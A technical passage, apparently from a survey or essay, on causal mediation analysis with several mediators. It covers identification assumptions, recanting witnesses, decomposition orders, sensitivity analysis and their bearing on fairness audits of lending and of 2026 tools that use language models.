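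The effect through an omitted mediator such as collateral just counts as part of the direct effect, unless collateral affects the score or shares a hidden cause with it. Sequential ignorability is harder to defend when mediators affect one another, as income, education, neighbourhood, debt and credit history probably do. Wu and colleagues add that researchers often don't know which variables these are, and that cost or privacy rules may prevent them from measuring the ones they know.

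### Counting the pairs of variables

Suppose the analyst treats k mediators as a block and asks only how much of the gap runs through any of them. The analyst must then rule out hidden common causes of A and Y, of A and each mediator, and of each mediator and Y, which makes 1 + k + k = 2k + 1 pairs of variables. A hidden cause shared by two mediators is not a problem if it affects neither A nor Y, because the analyst isn't separating the mediators' effects.

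To separate the effects of mediators that affect one another in a known order, the analyst must also defend the assumption for each pair of mediators. This adds k(k − 1)/2 pairs, for a total of (k + 1)(k + 2)/2.

| Number of mediators, k | Pairs to defend for a block | Pairs to defend for separate effects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 5 | 11 | 21 |
| 10 | 21 | 66 |

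For two mediators, the six pairs match the conditions on confounding that *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues, 2015) gives for separating the paths.

The number of pairs measures how much the analyst has to argue, not how large the bias is. If an analyst were 95% sure that each pair was unconfounded, and the judgements were independent, they would be 57% sure about all 11 pairs for a block of five mediators. They would be 34% sure about all 21 pairs needed to separate those mediators, and 3% sure about all 66 needed to separate ten. Real judgements aren't independent, because adjusting for one covariate, such as age, can remove confounding from many pairs at once, and one hidden cause can confound many. An analysis with 66 pairs and only weak hidden causes could be more accurate than one with three pairs and a strong hidden cause.

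Some questions also require assumptions about fewer pairs of variables. Under the conditions that Wu and colleagues review, the effect through the second mediator alone can still be identified when the first mediator and the outcome share a hidden common cause. That leaves five pairs that must be assumed to have no hidden common cause, instead of six.

The count for separate effects is based on an assumed order of the mediators, which can also be doubtful. Income affects credit scores, but where employers check applicants' credit, a poor score can also reduce income. Daniel and colleagues assume that the first mediator can affect the second but not the reverse, and they do not analyze cases where the direction is uncertain.

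### Four paths, 32 effects and 24 decompositions

Let M1 be income, which is high or low, and M2 the credit score, which is good or poor and depends partly on income. Group membership can reach the decision by four paths: directly, through income alone, through the score alone, and through income and then the score. Daniel and colleagues write the decision as a nested potential outcome with a separate setting for each path:

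Y(a, M1(a′), M2(a″, M1(a‴))).

Each setting is 0 or 1. Setting a controls the direct path, a′ the path through income alone, a″ the path through the score alone, and a‴ the path through income and then the score.

The effect along a path is the average change in Y when that path's setting switches from 0 to 1 and the settings of the other three paths stay fixed. There are eight ways to fix the other three, so each path has eight possible effects and the four paths have 32. To split up the total effect, the analyst switches the settings one at a time until all four have changed. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, and each gives a different decomposition. With a single mediator there are two orders, which give the two versions of the natural direct effect.

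A path can pass through or skip each mediator, so n mediators give 2ⁿ paths and (2ⁿ)! decompositions, where (2ⁿ)! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 2ⁿ. Three mediators give 8 paths and 40,320 decompositions, and five give 32 paths and about 2.6 × 10³⁵ decompositions. The number of versions of each effect also grows. *Semiparametric Estimation for Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Causally Ordered Mediators* (2020) gives 128 versions per path for three mediators.

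Having many definitions would be a smaller problem if the analyst could estimate them all and compare them. But most are out of reach even when there are no unmeasured confounders. Daniel and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the average of the nested outcome is a sum over incomes m and m* and scores s. Leaving out the covariates C, each term is

E[Y | A = a, M1 = m, M2 = s] × P(M2 = s | A = a″, M1 = m*) × P(M1(a‴) = m* | M1(a′) = m) × P(M1 = m | A = a′).

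The analyst can estimate three of these factors from the data. The fourth, P(M1(a‴) = m* | M1(a′) = m), links a person's income under one setting to their income under another. If a′ and a‴ are equal, the two incomes are the same, so the factor is 1 when m* equals m and 0 otherwise. If a′ and a‴ differ, the analyst needs the joint distribution of M1(0) and M1(1), meaning how often each pair of incomes would occur in the same person. As with L(0) and L(1), the analyst cannot learn this from any data.

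Only eight of the 32 effects avoid the problem. Four are versions of the direct effect, and four are versions of the effect through the score alone. Every effect through income alone, or through income and then the score, changes one income setting but not the other, so at least one side of the comparison mixes the two incomes. All 24 decompositions include both of those paths, so the analyst can't fully estimate any of them.

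A made-up lender shows how much the missing information can matter. It approves exactly those applicants who have both a high income and a good score, whatever their group. In group 0, 60% of applicants have high incomes, compared with 40% in group 1. In both groups, 90% of applicants with high incomes and 10% of those with low incomes have good scores. The lender therefore approves 54% of group 0 and 36% of group 1, a gap of 18 percentage points. The whole gap starts with income, because group membership affects the score and the decision only through income.

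How much of the gap runs through income alone depends on q, the share of applicants who would have a high income in both groups. Suppose the lender saw each applicant's group 1 income together with the score that would have followed from their group 0 income. The approval rate would then be 0.9q + 0.1(0.4 − q). The data are consistent with any q from 0% to 40%. The table gives the effects in percentage points for both orders of switching the two paths.

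| Share with a high income in both groups | Income alone, switched first | Income then score, switched second | Income then score, switched first | Income alone, switched second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −50 | +32 | −48 | +30 |
| 24% | −30.8 | +12.8 | −28.8 | +10.8 |
| 40% | −18 | 0 | −16 | −2 |

The two effects always add up to −18, but we can't tell from the data which row is right. The top row is far-fetched because it requires that nobody would have a high income in both groups. The middle row is correct if a person's two potential incomes are unrelated. The bottom row is correct if belonging to group 1 never raises anyone's income, which seems a reasonable assumption about a disadvantaged group. That assumption determines the two effects when income has only two levels, but not when it has more, because it doesn't specify how far each person's income would fall.

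Even in the bottom row, the answer depends on the order of switching. All 18 points are attributed to income if it is switched first, but only 2 if it is switched second, because the lender requires both a high income and a good score, so the effect of changing one depends on the other. Both problems would disappear if the lender awarded separate points for income and for the score, and approval rates rose in proportion to the total.

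The choice of order arises in real studies of disparities. *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a sequential decomposition, which switches off paths in a fixed order, and a reference-zero decomposition, which measures each path with the others at their baseline. Both give the same direct effect, but they can give different effects for the mediators. In the bottom row of the lender's table, measuring each path against group 0 would give −18 for the path through income alone and −16 for the path through income and then score. These effects total 34 points, but the gap is only 18.

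### The recanting witness

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, show how to spot the unidentifiable effects from the causal graph. The part of the lender's graph that matters has two paths that divide at income:

A → M1 → Y
A → M1 → M2 → Y

To find the effect through income alone, the analyst has to switch A on the upper path but not on the lower one. Income must then take its group 1 value where the lender sees it directly and its group 0 value where it affects the score. Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story.

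A variable R is a recanting witness if one of the paths under study runs from A through R to Y, while another path from R to Y is not under study. Avin and colleagues prove that when the graph contains such a variable, the effect along the paths under study can't be determined, even from the graph and the results of every possible experiment on its variables. If there is no recanting witness and no hidden common cause, experiments are enough to determine the effect.

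Their proof constructs two models that would give identical results in every experiment. In terms of income, the models correspond to two populations, each with three equally common types of people. In the first, one type would have a high income only in group 1 and the other two only in group 0. In the second, one type would have a high income in both groups, one only in group 0, and one in neither. In both populations, two thirds of people would have high incomes if assigned to group 0 and one third if assigned to group 1.

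Suppose that everyone with a high income has a good score and nobody else does. The lender approves anyone with a high income or a good score, and a random half of everyone else. If the lender saw the income each person would have in group 0, but the score that would follow from their income in group 1, it would approve everyone in the first population but only five sixths of the second, because people with low incomes in both groups would have an even chance of approval. The analyst could not tell which population they were studying by randomly assigning group, income and score, in any combination.

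An earlier mediator causes no problem if it affects the outcome only through the later one. Avin and colleagues illustrate this with AZT, an AIDS drug that in their example can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers. Pneumonia affects survival directly and through the antibiotics, so it is a recanting witness when researchers try to remove the part of AZT's effect that passes through antibiotics. Headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so researchers can remove the part that passes through painkillers. Similarly, income would cause no problem if it influenced the lender only through the credit score.

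*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) restates the rule in terms of the arrows that leave A. An analyst may give each of these arrows the value 0 or 1, but not both. The lender's graph has arrows from A to income, to the score and to the decision, so the analyst can study three effects: the effect through income and every route onward from it, the effect through the score but not income, and the direct effect.

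Hidden common causes make the rule stricter. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) extends it to "recanting districts", sets of variables linked by hidden common causes that together act as the witness. Neighbourhood and debt could form such a district if a hidden cause, such as family wealth, affected both. The analyst then could not separate a path through neighbourhood from a path through debt, even if neither variable affected the other. The analyst could still treat the two as a block if the hidden cause affected the decision only through them.

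### Heavy drinking and blood pressure in Izhevsk

A decomposition can still be stable in practice. Daniel and colleagues estimated all 32 effects of heavy drinking (A) on systolic blood pressure (Y) in data on 1,275 men from Izhevsk, Russia. The mediators were body mass index (M1) and the level of GGT, a liver enzyme (M2). They defined heavy drinking as more than 10 litres of pure alcohol in the past year, and estimated that it raised blood pressure by 7.63 mmHg in total (95% confidence interval 3.89 to 11.37).

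To fill in the missing joint distribution, Daniel and colleagues introduced a sensitivity parameter, κ. They removed the variation in body mass index explained by drinking and the background covariates. The square of κ is the share of the remaining variation that would be the same whether or not a man drank heavily. At κ = 0, his two potential body mass indexes are related only through the covariates. At κ = 1, a man who is heavier than expected under one drinking habit is heavier by the same amount under the other. The data contain no information about κ, so they repeated the analysis with values of 0, 0.5 and 1.

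| Path | Range across all eight versions and all three values of κ, in mmHg |
|---|---|
| Direct | 4.88 to 5.26 |
| Body mass index alone | −0.54 to −0.18 |
| GGT alone | 2.85 to 3.19 |
| Body mass index, then GGT | −0.14 to 0.06 |

All 24 decompositions gave similar results, and the choice of κ made little difference. This is probably because the study found only weak evidence of interactions between drinking and the mediators, and because little of the effect ran through body mass index. In the made-up lender example, by contrast, income and the score interact strongly, and the gap runs entirely through income. An earlier talk, *Causal mediation analysis with multiple causally-ordered mediators* (Daniel, De Stavola and Cousens, 2013), asked what an analyst should do if the decompositions disagreed, but left the question open.

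Varying κ tests only one assumption. It doesn't allow for hidden confounders, so the results still depend on age, socio-economic status and smoking being enough to control for confounding. The parameter also rules out a negative relationship between the two potential values of M1. For the lender, this restriction would exclude every value of q below 24%, but income alone could still account for anywhere from 18 to 30.8 points when the analyst switches that path first.

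Daniel and colleagues also warn that a yes-or-no measure of drinking is crude. Since GGT is a good indicator of how much someone really drinks, the analysis may wrongly attribute some of the direct effect of alcohol to GGT. A study of lending could go wrong in the same way if its records of race were inaccurate and an applicant's neighbourhood was a better guide to the race the lender perceived.

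### Recent ways to regain identification

*On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) confirms that researchers have not found a general way to separate the two paths through M1 without stronger assumptions. Three recent papers make progress by merging paths, restricting the mediators, or finding substitutes for an unmeasured mediator.

Kundu, Chen and Song (2026), in *Identification, Estimation, and Inference for Sequential Causally Ordered Mediation Pathways*, merge the paths. They combine every path whose first step is from A to a given mediator into one composite effect, so k ordered mediators give k composite effects and one direct effect. For the made-up lender, the composite effect through income is −18 points in every row of the table. In a linear model with two mediators, it is

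(effect of A on M1) × (effect of M1 on Y + effect of M1 on M2 × effect of M2 on Y).

Kundu and colleagues assume that the analyst knows the order of the mediators and that there is no hidden confounding of the exposure, the mediators or the outcome. They also assume cross-world independence between the mediators and the outcome, and between different mediators, and they rule out post-treatment confounders outside the chain. To separate the two paths through M1, they would also need M1(0) and M1(1) to be independent given the covariates, which they say rarely holds in practice. In the lender example, someone who would earn more than expected as a member of one group would have to be no more likely than anyone else to earn a high income as a member of the other.

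A composite effect may combine paths that a fairness analysis needs to separate. Suppose income affects which neighbourhood people live in, and the lender uses both. If a court accepts income as a criterion but regards neighbourhood as a proxy for race, the composite effect through income adds an acceptable path to an unacceptable one. A linear model would again avoid the problem, because the analyst could multiply the coefficients along each path. But that model assumes that income has the same effect on the lender's decision in good and bad neighbourhoods.

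Merging doesn't remove the dependence on order either. In *Monotonic Path-Specific Effects*, Opacic (2025) notes that K ordered mediators still allow (K + 1)! identifiable decompositions, which is 6 for two mediators and 24 for three. His own method leaves only one, but it applies to mediators with a property he calls monotonicity, meaning that each must be 0 if the previous one is 0. In his study of how finishing high school affects earnings, the mediators are attending college, completing college and entering graduate school, and nobody can take one of these steps without completing the one before.

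If a person who hasn't finished high school can't attend college, then M1(0), college attendance without finishing high school, is 0 for everyone. The analyst therefore doesn't have to guess its joint distribution with attendance after finishing. There also can't be a path from high school to completing college that skips attending it. The analyst can identify all the remaining paths, which include the direct one, the one that stops at attending college, and the one that continues to a degree. Opacic's method doesn't need cross-world independence, and it allows confounders that earlier steps affect, as long as the analyst measures them. In data on young Americans, he found that most of the return to finishing high school was direct, because few of those whose schooling it would change would go on to the later steps.

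Protected attributes rarely satisfy monotonicity, which would require that nobody in group 0 could have a high value of M1, such as a high income. A law barring women from university would satisfy it if the next mediator were a profession open only to graduates. Ordinary differences in income or education do not, since both groups include people with high incomes and people with degrees.

Wu and colleagues use two proxies, Z and W, in place of an earlier mediator that the analyst can't measure. If the mediator is income, the proxies might be two imperfect records of it that the lender never sees. Among people with the same income, group and covariates, Z must be unrelated to the score and the decision. Among people with the same income and covariates, W must be unrelated to group membership, Z and the score. A survey answer would fail as W if one group understated its income more than the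 other, though it might still serve as Z.

The proxies must also carry enough information about income. If income has five categories, each proxy needs at least five, and its distribution must vary enough with income to distinguish the income categories. The analyst then solves equations for "bridge functions", which stand in for the relationships that involve the missing income data. Wu and colleagues still assume cross-world independence, and their method recovers only the effect along the path from A to the score to the decision. It does not separate the effects along the two paths that pass through income.

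## The case for keeping the assumption and testing its strength

Many of the difficulties with sequential ignorability come from trying to separate mediators from one another. An analyst can avoid most of these difficulties by estimating only how much of a disparity runs through all the measured mediators together. Proponents of keeping the assumption therefore recommend splitting the indirect effect only when the question requires it. They also recommend measuring as many background covariates as possible and reporting how badly the assumption would have to fail to overturn the result.

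Without any assumption about the mediators, the lender's direct effect could lie anywhere in a range of 100 percentage points, which leaves little to report. Imai and colleagues accept that sequential ignorability may be too strong in many applied settings, but they use it as a starting point and call sensitivity analysis essential. They also point out that background covariates alone can sometimes deal with the main source of confounding. In the Klan rally experiment, for example, a questionnaire beforehand could have measured the students' political ideology. For the lender, age and region might serve this purpose. Education can't, because group membership may affect it, but the lender can include it as a mediator.

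### Treating the mediators as a block

An analyst can treat mediators as a block by replacing the single mediator M with a list, such as income and credit score. The direct effect is the change from switching A while every mediator on the list keeps its group 0 value. The indirect effect is the change from changing all the mediators on the list at once. The condition on M now applies to the whole list, so among applicants with the same group and covariates, the combination of income and score must be unrelated to how the lender would treat any given combination.

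Suppose a lender decides how much to lend and offers group 1 $12,000 less on average. Membership of group 1 lowers income by $10,000 and the credit score by 40 points, and 30 of those points are due to the lower income. The lender adds $400 to an offer for each extra $1,000 of income at a given score, and $200 for each extra point at a given income. The analyst fits one regression for the offer, with group, income and score all included, and one regression for each mediator. The indirect effect is then the sum of two products:

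(−10 × $400) + (−40 × $200) = −$4,000 − $8,000 = −$12,000.

The direct effect is zero, so this lender treats applicants with the same income and score alike.

Now suppose that numeracy, which the analyst hasn't measured, raises both income and credit scores, but the lender never tests it. Among applicants with the same group, income and score, numeracy doesn't affect the offer. The figures of $400 and $200 are still correct, and so is the split between direct and indirect effects.

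Numerate applicants have higher incomes and better scores, and the lender rewards them for the scores, so an analyst who studied income alone would attribute some of that reward to income. Numeracy confounds this analysis because it affects the offer through the score, which the analyst left out. Studying the score alone has the same problem, and it also makes income a post-treatment confounder. When income and the score are analyzed together as a block, income is treated as a mediator instead.

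Any measured post-treatment confounder can be added to the block in this way, but this changes what the effects mean. Once education is in the block, for example, any reward the lender gives for a degree counts as part of the indirect effect instead of the direct one. Using a block does not prevent bias from an unmeasured cause that affects the decision other than through the block, such as carefulness that shows in the paperwork.

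### Shares that add up to more than 100%

Researchers often report the proportion mediated, which is an indirect effect divided by the total effect. When they calculate it for one mediator at a time, the proportions can add up to more than 100%, even if the effects along every path have the same sign and every estimate is correct.

One reason is double counting. In the example above, the $12,000 gap has three parts:

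| Path | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Group → income → offer | −$4,000 |
| Group → income → score → offer | −$6,000 |
| Group → score → offer | −$2,000 |

The effect through income is −$10,000, or 83% of the gap, and the effect through the score is −$8,000, or 67%. These percentages add up to 150% because both effects include the path through both income and the score. Treating the two mediators as a block counts that path only once.

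Interaction between mediators can also keep their shares from adding up to 100%, even if neither mediator affects the other. Suppose a lender approves anyone with a high income or a good credit score, and an applicant would have both in group 0 but neither in group 1. The applicant is refused in group 1, but restoring either one would be enough for approval. Each mediator therefore accounts for the whole refusal, and the shares add up to 200%.

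The third possible reason is an unmeasured mediator that works in the opposite direction and makes the total effect smaller than the sum of the effects through the measured mediators. A total above 100% is therefore a warning, but a total below 100% doesn't show that the separate analyses were sound. A more direct check is to test whether the mediators are still correlated after adjusting for group and covariates. If they are, one mediator may affect another or they may share a hidden cause, and either would undermine the separate analyses.

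### Mediators with a hidden cause in common

*Causal Mediation Analysis in Presence of Multiple Mediators Uncausally Related* (Jérolon, Baglietto and colleagues, 2018) works out what an analyst can learn when mediators don't affect one another but share an unmeasured cause. It replaces sequential ignorability with a version for several mediators. The first part is that, given the covariates, no unmeasured variable confounds A with the outcome or with any mediator. The second part is that the outcome and the mediators, taken jointly, share no hidden background cause and no post-treatment confounder outside the set of mediators. A hidden cause of the mediators, such as numeracy, violates the usual assumption for each mediator separately but not this one.

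They tested the difference on simulated data in which each person had a 30% chance of having A = 1, and U was a hidden cause with an average of 0 and a variance of 1:

M1 = 1 + 4A + 2U + noise
M2 = 2 + 6A + 3U + noise
Y = 1 + 10A + 5M1 + 4M2 + noise

The true direct effect is 10. The effect through M1 is 4 × 5 = 20, and the effect through M2 is 6 × 4 = 24. The table gives estimates of these effects when the analyst has no data on U.

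| Effect | True value | M1 alone | M2 alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through M1 | 20 | 38.45 | | 20.00 |
| Through M2 | 24 | | 40.86 | 23.24 |
| Through both | 44 | | | 43.25 |
| Direct | 10 | 14.75 | 12.46 | 9.98 |

The separate analyses attribute 72% of the total effect to M1 and 76% to M2, but the true shares are 37% and 44%. Among people with the same A, an extra unit of M1 comes with 1.2 extra units of M2 on average, because U raises both. Each unit of M2 adds 4 to the outcome, so M1 appears to add 5 + 4.8 = 9.8 per unit, nearly twice its real effect of 5.

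Measuring U corrected the estimated indirect effects in the separate analyses to 19.38 and 21.63. But the estimated direct effects rose to 35.00 and 32.80, because each analysis included the other mediator's contribution in the direct effect. In a fairness audit, this would make a lender that relies on two neutral criteria appear to discriminate directly.

The effects for individual mediators in the last column of the table require a further assumption. The effect through M1 alone depends on how often each value of M1(1) occurs in the same person as each value of M2(0), which no one can observe. Jérolon and colleagues assume that the correlation between two mediators is the same whether both take their values under the same A or under different ones. In a linear model without interactions, this assumption doesn't affect the answer, because the average outcome depends only on the average of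 each mediator, but it does matter when the decision is yes or no. The simulations satisfied the assumption by design, so they show that the estimation method works but not that real mediators satisfy the assumption.

### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

A block still leaves the analyst exposed to causes like carefulness, which affect both a mediator and the decision directly. Imai and colleagues propose measuring how much confounding of this kind a result could withstand. They use the same linear model as in their argument that observational data can't settle the indirect effect:

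M = α₂ + β₂A + ε₂
Y = α₃ + β₃A + γM + ε₃

The indirect effect is β₂γ, and the sensitivity parameter ρ is the correlation between the two error terms. Sequential ignorability implies that ρ is zero. If careful people have both better finances than the model predicts and better treatment than their finances explain, ρ is positive.

Once the analyst picks a value for ρ, the data determine the indirect effect. To see why, leave the mediator out and regress Y on A alone. Call the error term in this regression ε₁. Substituting the first equation into the second gives ε₁ = γε₂ + ε₃, so the leftover variation in the decision is partly the mediator's doing and partly not. Write σ₁ and σ₂ for the standard deviations of ε₁ and ε₂, and r for the correlation between them. The analyst can estimate all three. Solving for γ gives

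indirect effect = (β₂σ₁/σ₂) × [r − ρ√((1 − r²)/(1 − ρ²))].

The bracket is zero when ρ equals r, the correlation between mediator and decision within groups. If hidden causes account for all of that correlation, the mediator has no effect. An analyst can therefore use two ordinary regressions to find the value of ρ at which the mediator's effect is zero.

Suppose another lender offers $5,000 less to group 1 than to group 0, on average. Group 1's financial profile is half a standard deviation lower (β₂ = −0.5 and σ₂ = 1), offers within each group have a standard deviation of $10,000, and r is 0.4. The total effect is −$5,000 for every value of ρ, so if the indirect effect changes, the direct effect changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

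| ρ | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.55 | −$5,000 | $0 |
| −0.2 | −$2,900 | −$2,100 |
| 0 | −$2,000 | −$3,000 |
| 0.2 | −$1,100 | −$3,900 |
| 0.4 | $0 | −$5,000 |
| 0.6 | +$1,400 | −$6,400 |

The direct and indirect effects reach zero at different values of ρ. Carefulness would make ρ positive, which weakens the finding that finances explain part of the gap but strengthens the finding of direct discrimination. To eliminate the direct effect, a hidden cause would have to improve people's finances while making the lender less generous to them, or the reverse.

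Few people have a feel for whether a correlation of 0.4 between error terms is large. Imai and colleagues therefore restate ρ in terms of how much a single hidden cause U explains:

ρ² = (share of leftover variance in M due to U) × (share of leftover variance in Y due to U).

Leftover variance is the variance that the variables already in each equation don't explain. For the lender, the product of the shares a hidden cause explains in the two equations has to reach 0.16 to eliminate the indirect effect. A hidden cause could do this by explaining 40% of the leftover variance in both finances and offers, or 20% of one and 80% of the other. If it explains less than 16% of either, it can't eliminate the effect. The analyst can compare these figures with the shares that a measured covariate explains. If region explains 5% of each, a hidden cause as strong as region would produce a ρ of only 0.05.

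### The media-framing experiment

Imai and colleagues applied the method to the Klan rally experiment on 136 students. The report that presented the rally as a threat to public order raised students' concern for public order by 0.674 points. It lowered their tolerance for the Klan by 0.540 points on a seven-point scale, although the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.206 to 0.126. Under sequential ignorability, the effect through concern for public order was −0.510 (−0.969 to −0.051), nearly all of the total effect.

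The sign of this indirect effect would reverse only if ρ were below −0.68, though the confidence interval includes zero once ρ falls to −0.49. Ideology, the hidden cause that most concerned Imai and colleagues, would probably push concern for order and tolerance for the Klan in the same direction. That would make ρ positive and the indirect effect even more negative. Imai and colleagues conclude that the direction of the effect is fairly robust.

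They also report that the sign does not change as long as the hidden cause explains less than 27.7% of the leftover variance in either the mediator or the outcome. The formula for ρ² gives a higher threshold of about 46% (0.68²), so the result may withstand more hidden confounding than they reported.

The direct effect is much less robust. It is −0.540 + 0.510 = −0.030, and by the same formula a ρ of about 0.05 would make it positive. Confounding by ideology, which does not threaten the indirect effect, would push ρ in that direction. The experiment was not about discrimination, and the direct effect mattered little to its purpose. But fairness analysts often care most about the direct effect, so a reassuring threshold for the indirect effect is not enough for them.

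The method has other limits. Its formula assumes a linear model, although Imai and colleagues describe versions for yes-or-no variables and say that analysis without a parametric model is considerably harder. It handles only one mediator, but each mediator in a block could have its own correlation with the outcome's error term. It also covers only hidden causes that A does not affect, so a high threshold for ρ gives no indication of how much bias post-treatment confounders could cause.

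### When one mediator affects another

Imai and Yamamoto's *Identification and Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Causal Mechanisms* (2012, published 2013) addresses part of this problem. They distinguish the mediator of interest, M, from an alternative mediator, W, which may affect both M and the outcome, Y. For the lender, M could be the credit score and W income. The analyst must measure W, and nothing unmeasured may confound A, W, M and Y.

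They argue that the usual regression model with two mediators doesn't really address this situation. It gives each mediator its own equation and adds up the products, which yields the separate effects only if neither mediator affects the other. But if neither does and sequential ignorability holds, the analyst could have studied each mediator on its own.

Even without confounding, an analyst can't always get the indirect effect by multiplying the average effect of A on M by the average effect of M on Y. In a made-up population from Imai and Yamamoto, A raises the share of people with M = 1 by 20 percentage points, and setting M to 1 raises the share with Y = 1 by 20 points. The product is +4 points, but the indirect effect is −20 points. For 30% of people, A switches on a mediator that harms them. For another 10%, A switches off a mediator that would have harmed them. Nobody else's mediator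 responds to A, so the people who benefit from M contribute nothing to the indirect effect.

With a measured W, Imai and Yamamoto relax Robins's assumption of no interaction to

Y(1, m, W(1)) − Y(0, m, W(0)) = B + h × m.

B can differ from person to person, but h must be the same for everyone. For example, a lender may penalise group 1 more heavily at low credit scores than at high ones, as long as the penalty changes by the same amount per point for every applicant. With this assumption and a linear model, the data determine the indirect effect through M.

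If h varies between people, the analyst needs the average of h × M, which is the product of the two averages plus a correction:

(correlation between h and M) × (standard deviation of h) × (standard deviation of M).

The data don't determine the first two terms, the correlation and the standard deviation of h. Imai and Yamamoto let the correlation take any value from −1 to 1 and report how the possible range of the effect widens as the standard deviation of h grows. If credit scores have a standard deviation of 50 points and the penalty per point has a standard deviation of $20, the correction is at most $1,000 in either direction.

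They reanalysed an experiment in which Druckman and Nelson had 261 people read an article about a proposed campaign finance reform that emphasised either its benefits or its drawbacks. The mediator of interest was how important readers thought free speech was, and the alternative mediator was what they believed the reform would do. Under the assumption that the two mediators were independent, the effect through free speech was 28.6% of the total and weakly significant, with an interval from 0.025 to 0.625. The effect would have reached zero at a ρ of −0.43.

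When Imai and Yamamoto allowed beliefs about the reform to affect the importance of free speech, the interval became −0.021 to 0.648, and the effect was no longer significant at the 90% level. The range of possible effects included zero once the standard deviation of h reached 0.195, about half its largest possible value. At that point, variation in h would explain 15.9% of the total variance in support for the reform. Allowing one measured mediator to affect the other was enough to weaken the conclusion, even without allowing for hidden causes.

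### Two fairness tools from 2026

Recent software makes this kind of analysis available to people who may never have heard of sequential ignorability. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues, April 2026) introduced one such tool, FAIRMIND. The user supplies a dataset and identifies the columns that hold the protected attribute, outcome, confounders and mediators. The tool calculates the effects, and a language model writes a report on them.

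FAIRMIND uses the standard fairness model of Plečko and Bareinboim, which sorts variables into those four roles and assumes no hidden confounding between them. The model doesn't specify how the mediators relate to one another, so a hidden cause that only the mediators share doesn't bias estimates of the overall direct and indirect effects.

The tool also divides the indirect effect among the mediators. It arranges them in causal order and switches them one at a time from their group 0 to their group 1 distributions. Each mediator's contribution is the change in the outcome when it is switched. If income comes first and credit score second, the formula accounts for the change in credit score caused by the new income, so income's contribution includes its effect through the score. If neither mediator affects the other, either order is legitimate, and the two orders can give different results.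 Berarducci and colleagues prove that order makes no difference if the model is linear and the mediators are independent given the protected attribute and confounders.

This division needs a stronger assumption than the overall effects do. The proof treats each mediator's source of random variation as independent of the others', and numeracy would violate that assumption. The paper states such a condition in its result on dividing up confounders but not in its result on dividing up mediators.

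The paper's two examples show that much can also depend on the role the user gives each variable. Both use census data to estimate how being female rather than male affects the chance of a low income.

| | First analysis | Second analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Confounders | Education | Relationship, native country |
| Mediators | Hours worked | Hours worked, occupation |
| Gap between the sexes | About 19 points | 17.4 points |
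| Direct effect | About 16 points | −0.5 points |

In the second analysis, confounding accounts for 97% of the gap, nearly all of it due to the relationship variable. Berarducci and colleagues infer that there is no substantial discrimination, though they call their interpretation of this variable's role speculative. But the variable has values such as "husband" and "wife", which depend on a person's sex. Treating it as a confounder breaks the rule that C may contain only variables A does not affect. Nabi and Shpitser, who treated marital status as a mediator in closely related data, found a large unfair effect. Positivity is also in doubt, because the data can contain few female husbands. FAIRMIND adds an artificial count to every possible value, so it produces an answer even for combinations that never occur.

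The instructions for the language model require it to say which group does worse and whether the direct, indirect or spurious effect is mainly responsible. They don't require it to state the assumptions or say how much the results would change if they were violated. A reader could therefore get a clear verdict without learning that it depends on where the user put one variable.

*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) applies the same model to text. In its example, an analyst asks a language model for stories about fictional job applicants to test an employment service. The analyst wants to remove the direct effects of sex on employment and salary but keep differences that arise through education. The method fits a model to real survey data, takes a causal diagram from a library or asks a language model to propose one, and adjusts the data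 to remove the chosen effects. It then draws each applicant's education, employment and salary from the adjusted data and has the language model write a story based on them.

Okanović and colleagues explicitly assume, in addition to the standard fairness model, that the random variation behind each generated attribute is independent of the rest. The assumption allows sex and age to share a hidden cause, but not education and salary, so it rules out family connections that help with both.

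How much this matters depends on which effects the analyst removes. If the analyst removes every effect of sex on the generated attributes, the method gives women and men of the same age the same distribution of education, employment and salary. This is a statistical property of the output, so it holds even if education and salary share a hidden cause. But if the analyst removes the direct effect and keeps the effect through education, a hidden cause such as family connections would distort the estimate of education's effect.

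Permitted routes must also satisfy backward closure, which means that an analyst who permits differences through a variable must also permit differences through any cause of it that sex affects. Permitting education satisfies this condition, but permitting employment alone does not, because education affects employment. In such cases the method assumes that people keep their rank when the variables that affect them change, much like the condition for which Andrews and Didelez knew of no practical application.

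Okanović and colleagues tested the method with four language models, three US surveys and a synthetic population. When they removed all effects and allowed no exceptions, the remaining gap was statistically indistinguishable from zero in all 20 comparisons. They measured effects with the same diagrams the method used to remove them, and the synthetic population had independent random variation by construction. The tests therefore show that the method removes the effects defined by its diagrams, but can't establish that the diagrams are right. Okanović and colleagues say that removing effects requires a credible diagram, and they leave sensitivity to errors in the diagram for future work.

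### Which mediator is objectionable?

Both tools separate the mediators because users want to know which ones are responsible, and they can't learn this from the effect of a whole block. In Nabi and Shpitser's construction firm, the block effect would combine a reasonable strength test with an unacceptable penalty for having children. A block can also hide mediators that offset one another, as Jérolon and colleagues found when they studied hormone replacement therapy and breast cancer in a French cohort. In their data, the therapy raised the risk by 2.5 and 1.2 percentage points through two measures of breast density, and lowered it by 1.5 points through body mass index. A reader who saw only the combined figure of 2.2 points wouldn't know how large the largest effect was or that one of the effects was protective. A lender's block effect could even be zero because a lenient rule on income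 offset a harsh rule on neighbourhood.

One reply is that some disputes concern only the direct effect, such as an applicant's claim that the lender treats people with the same finances differently. Treating the mediators as a block gives the most defensible estimate of that effect, and splitting the indirect effect among them would add assumptions without changing the estimate.

When the mediators matter, the analyst may be able to group them into two blocks, one for criteria a court would accept and one for the rest. Hidden causes shared by mediators in the same block are then harmless, and the analyst has to rule out only those that link the two blocks. The blocks also need a causal order. If the acceptable mediators come first, the analyst can estimate the effect through them, including any paths that continue through the second block, and then the additional effect through the second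 block alone.

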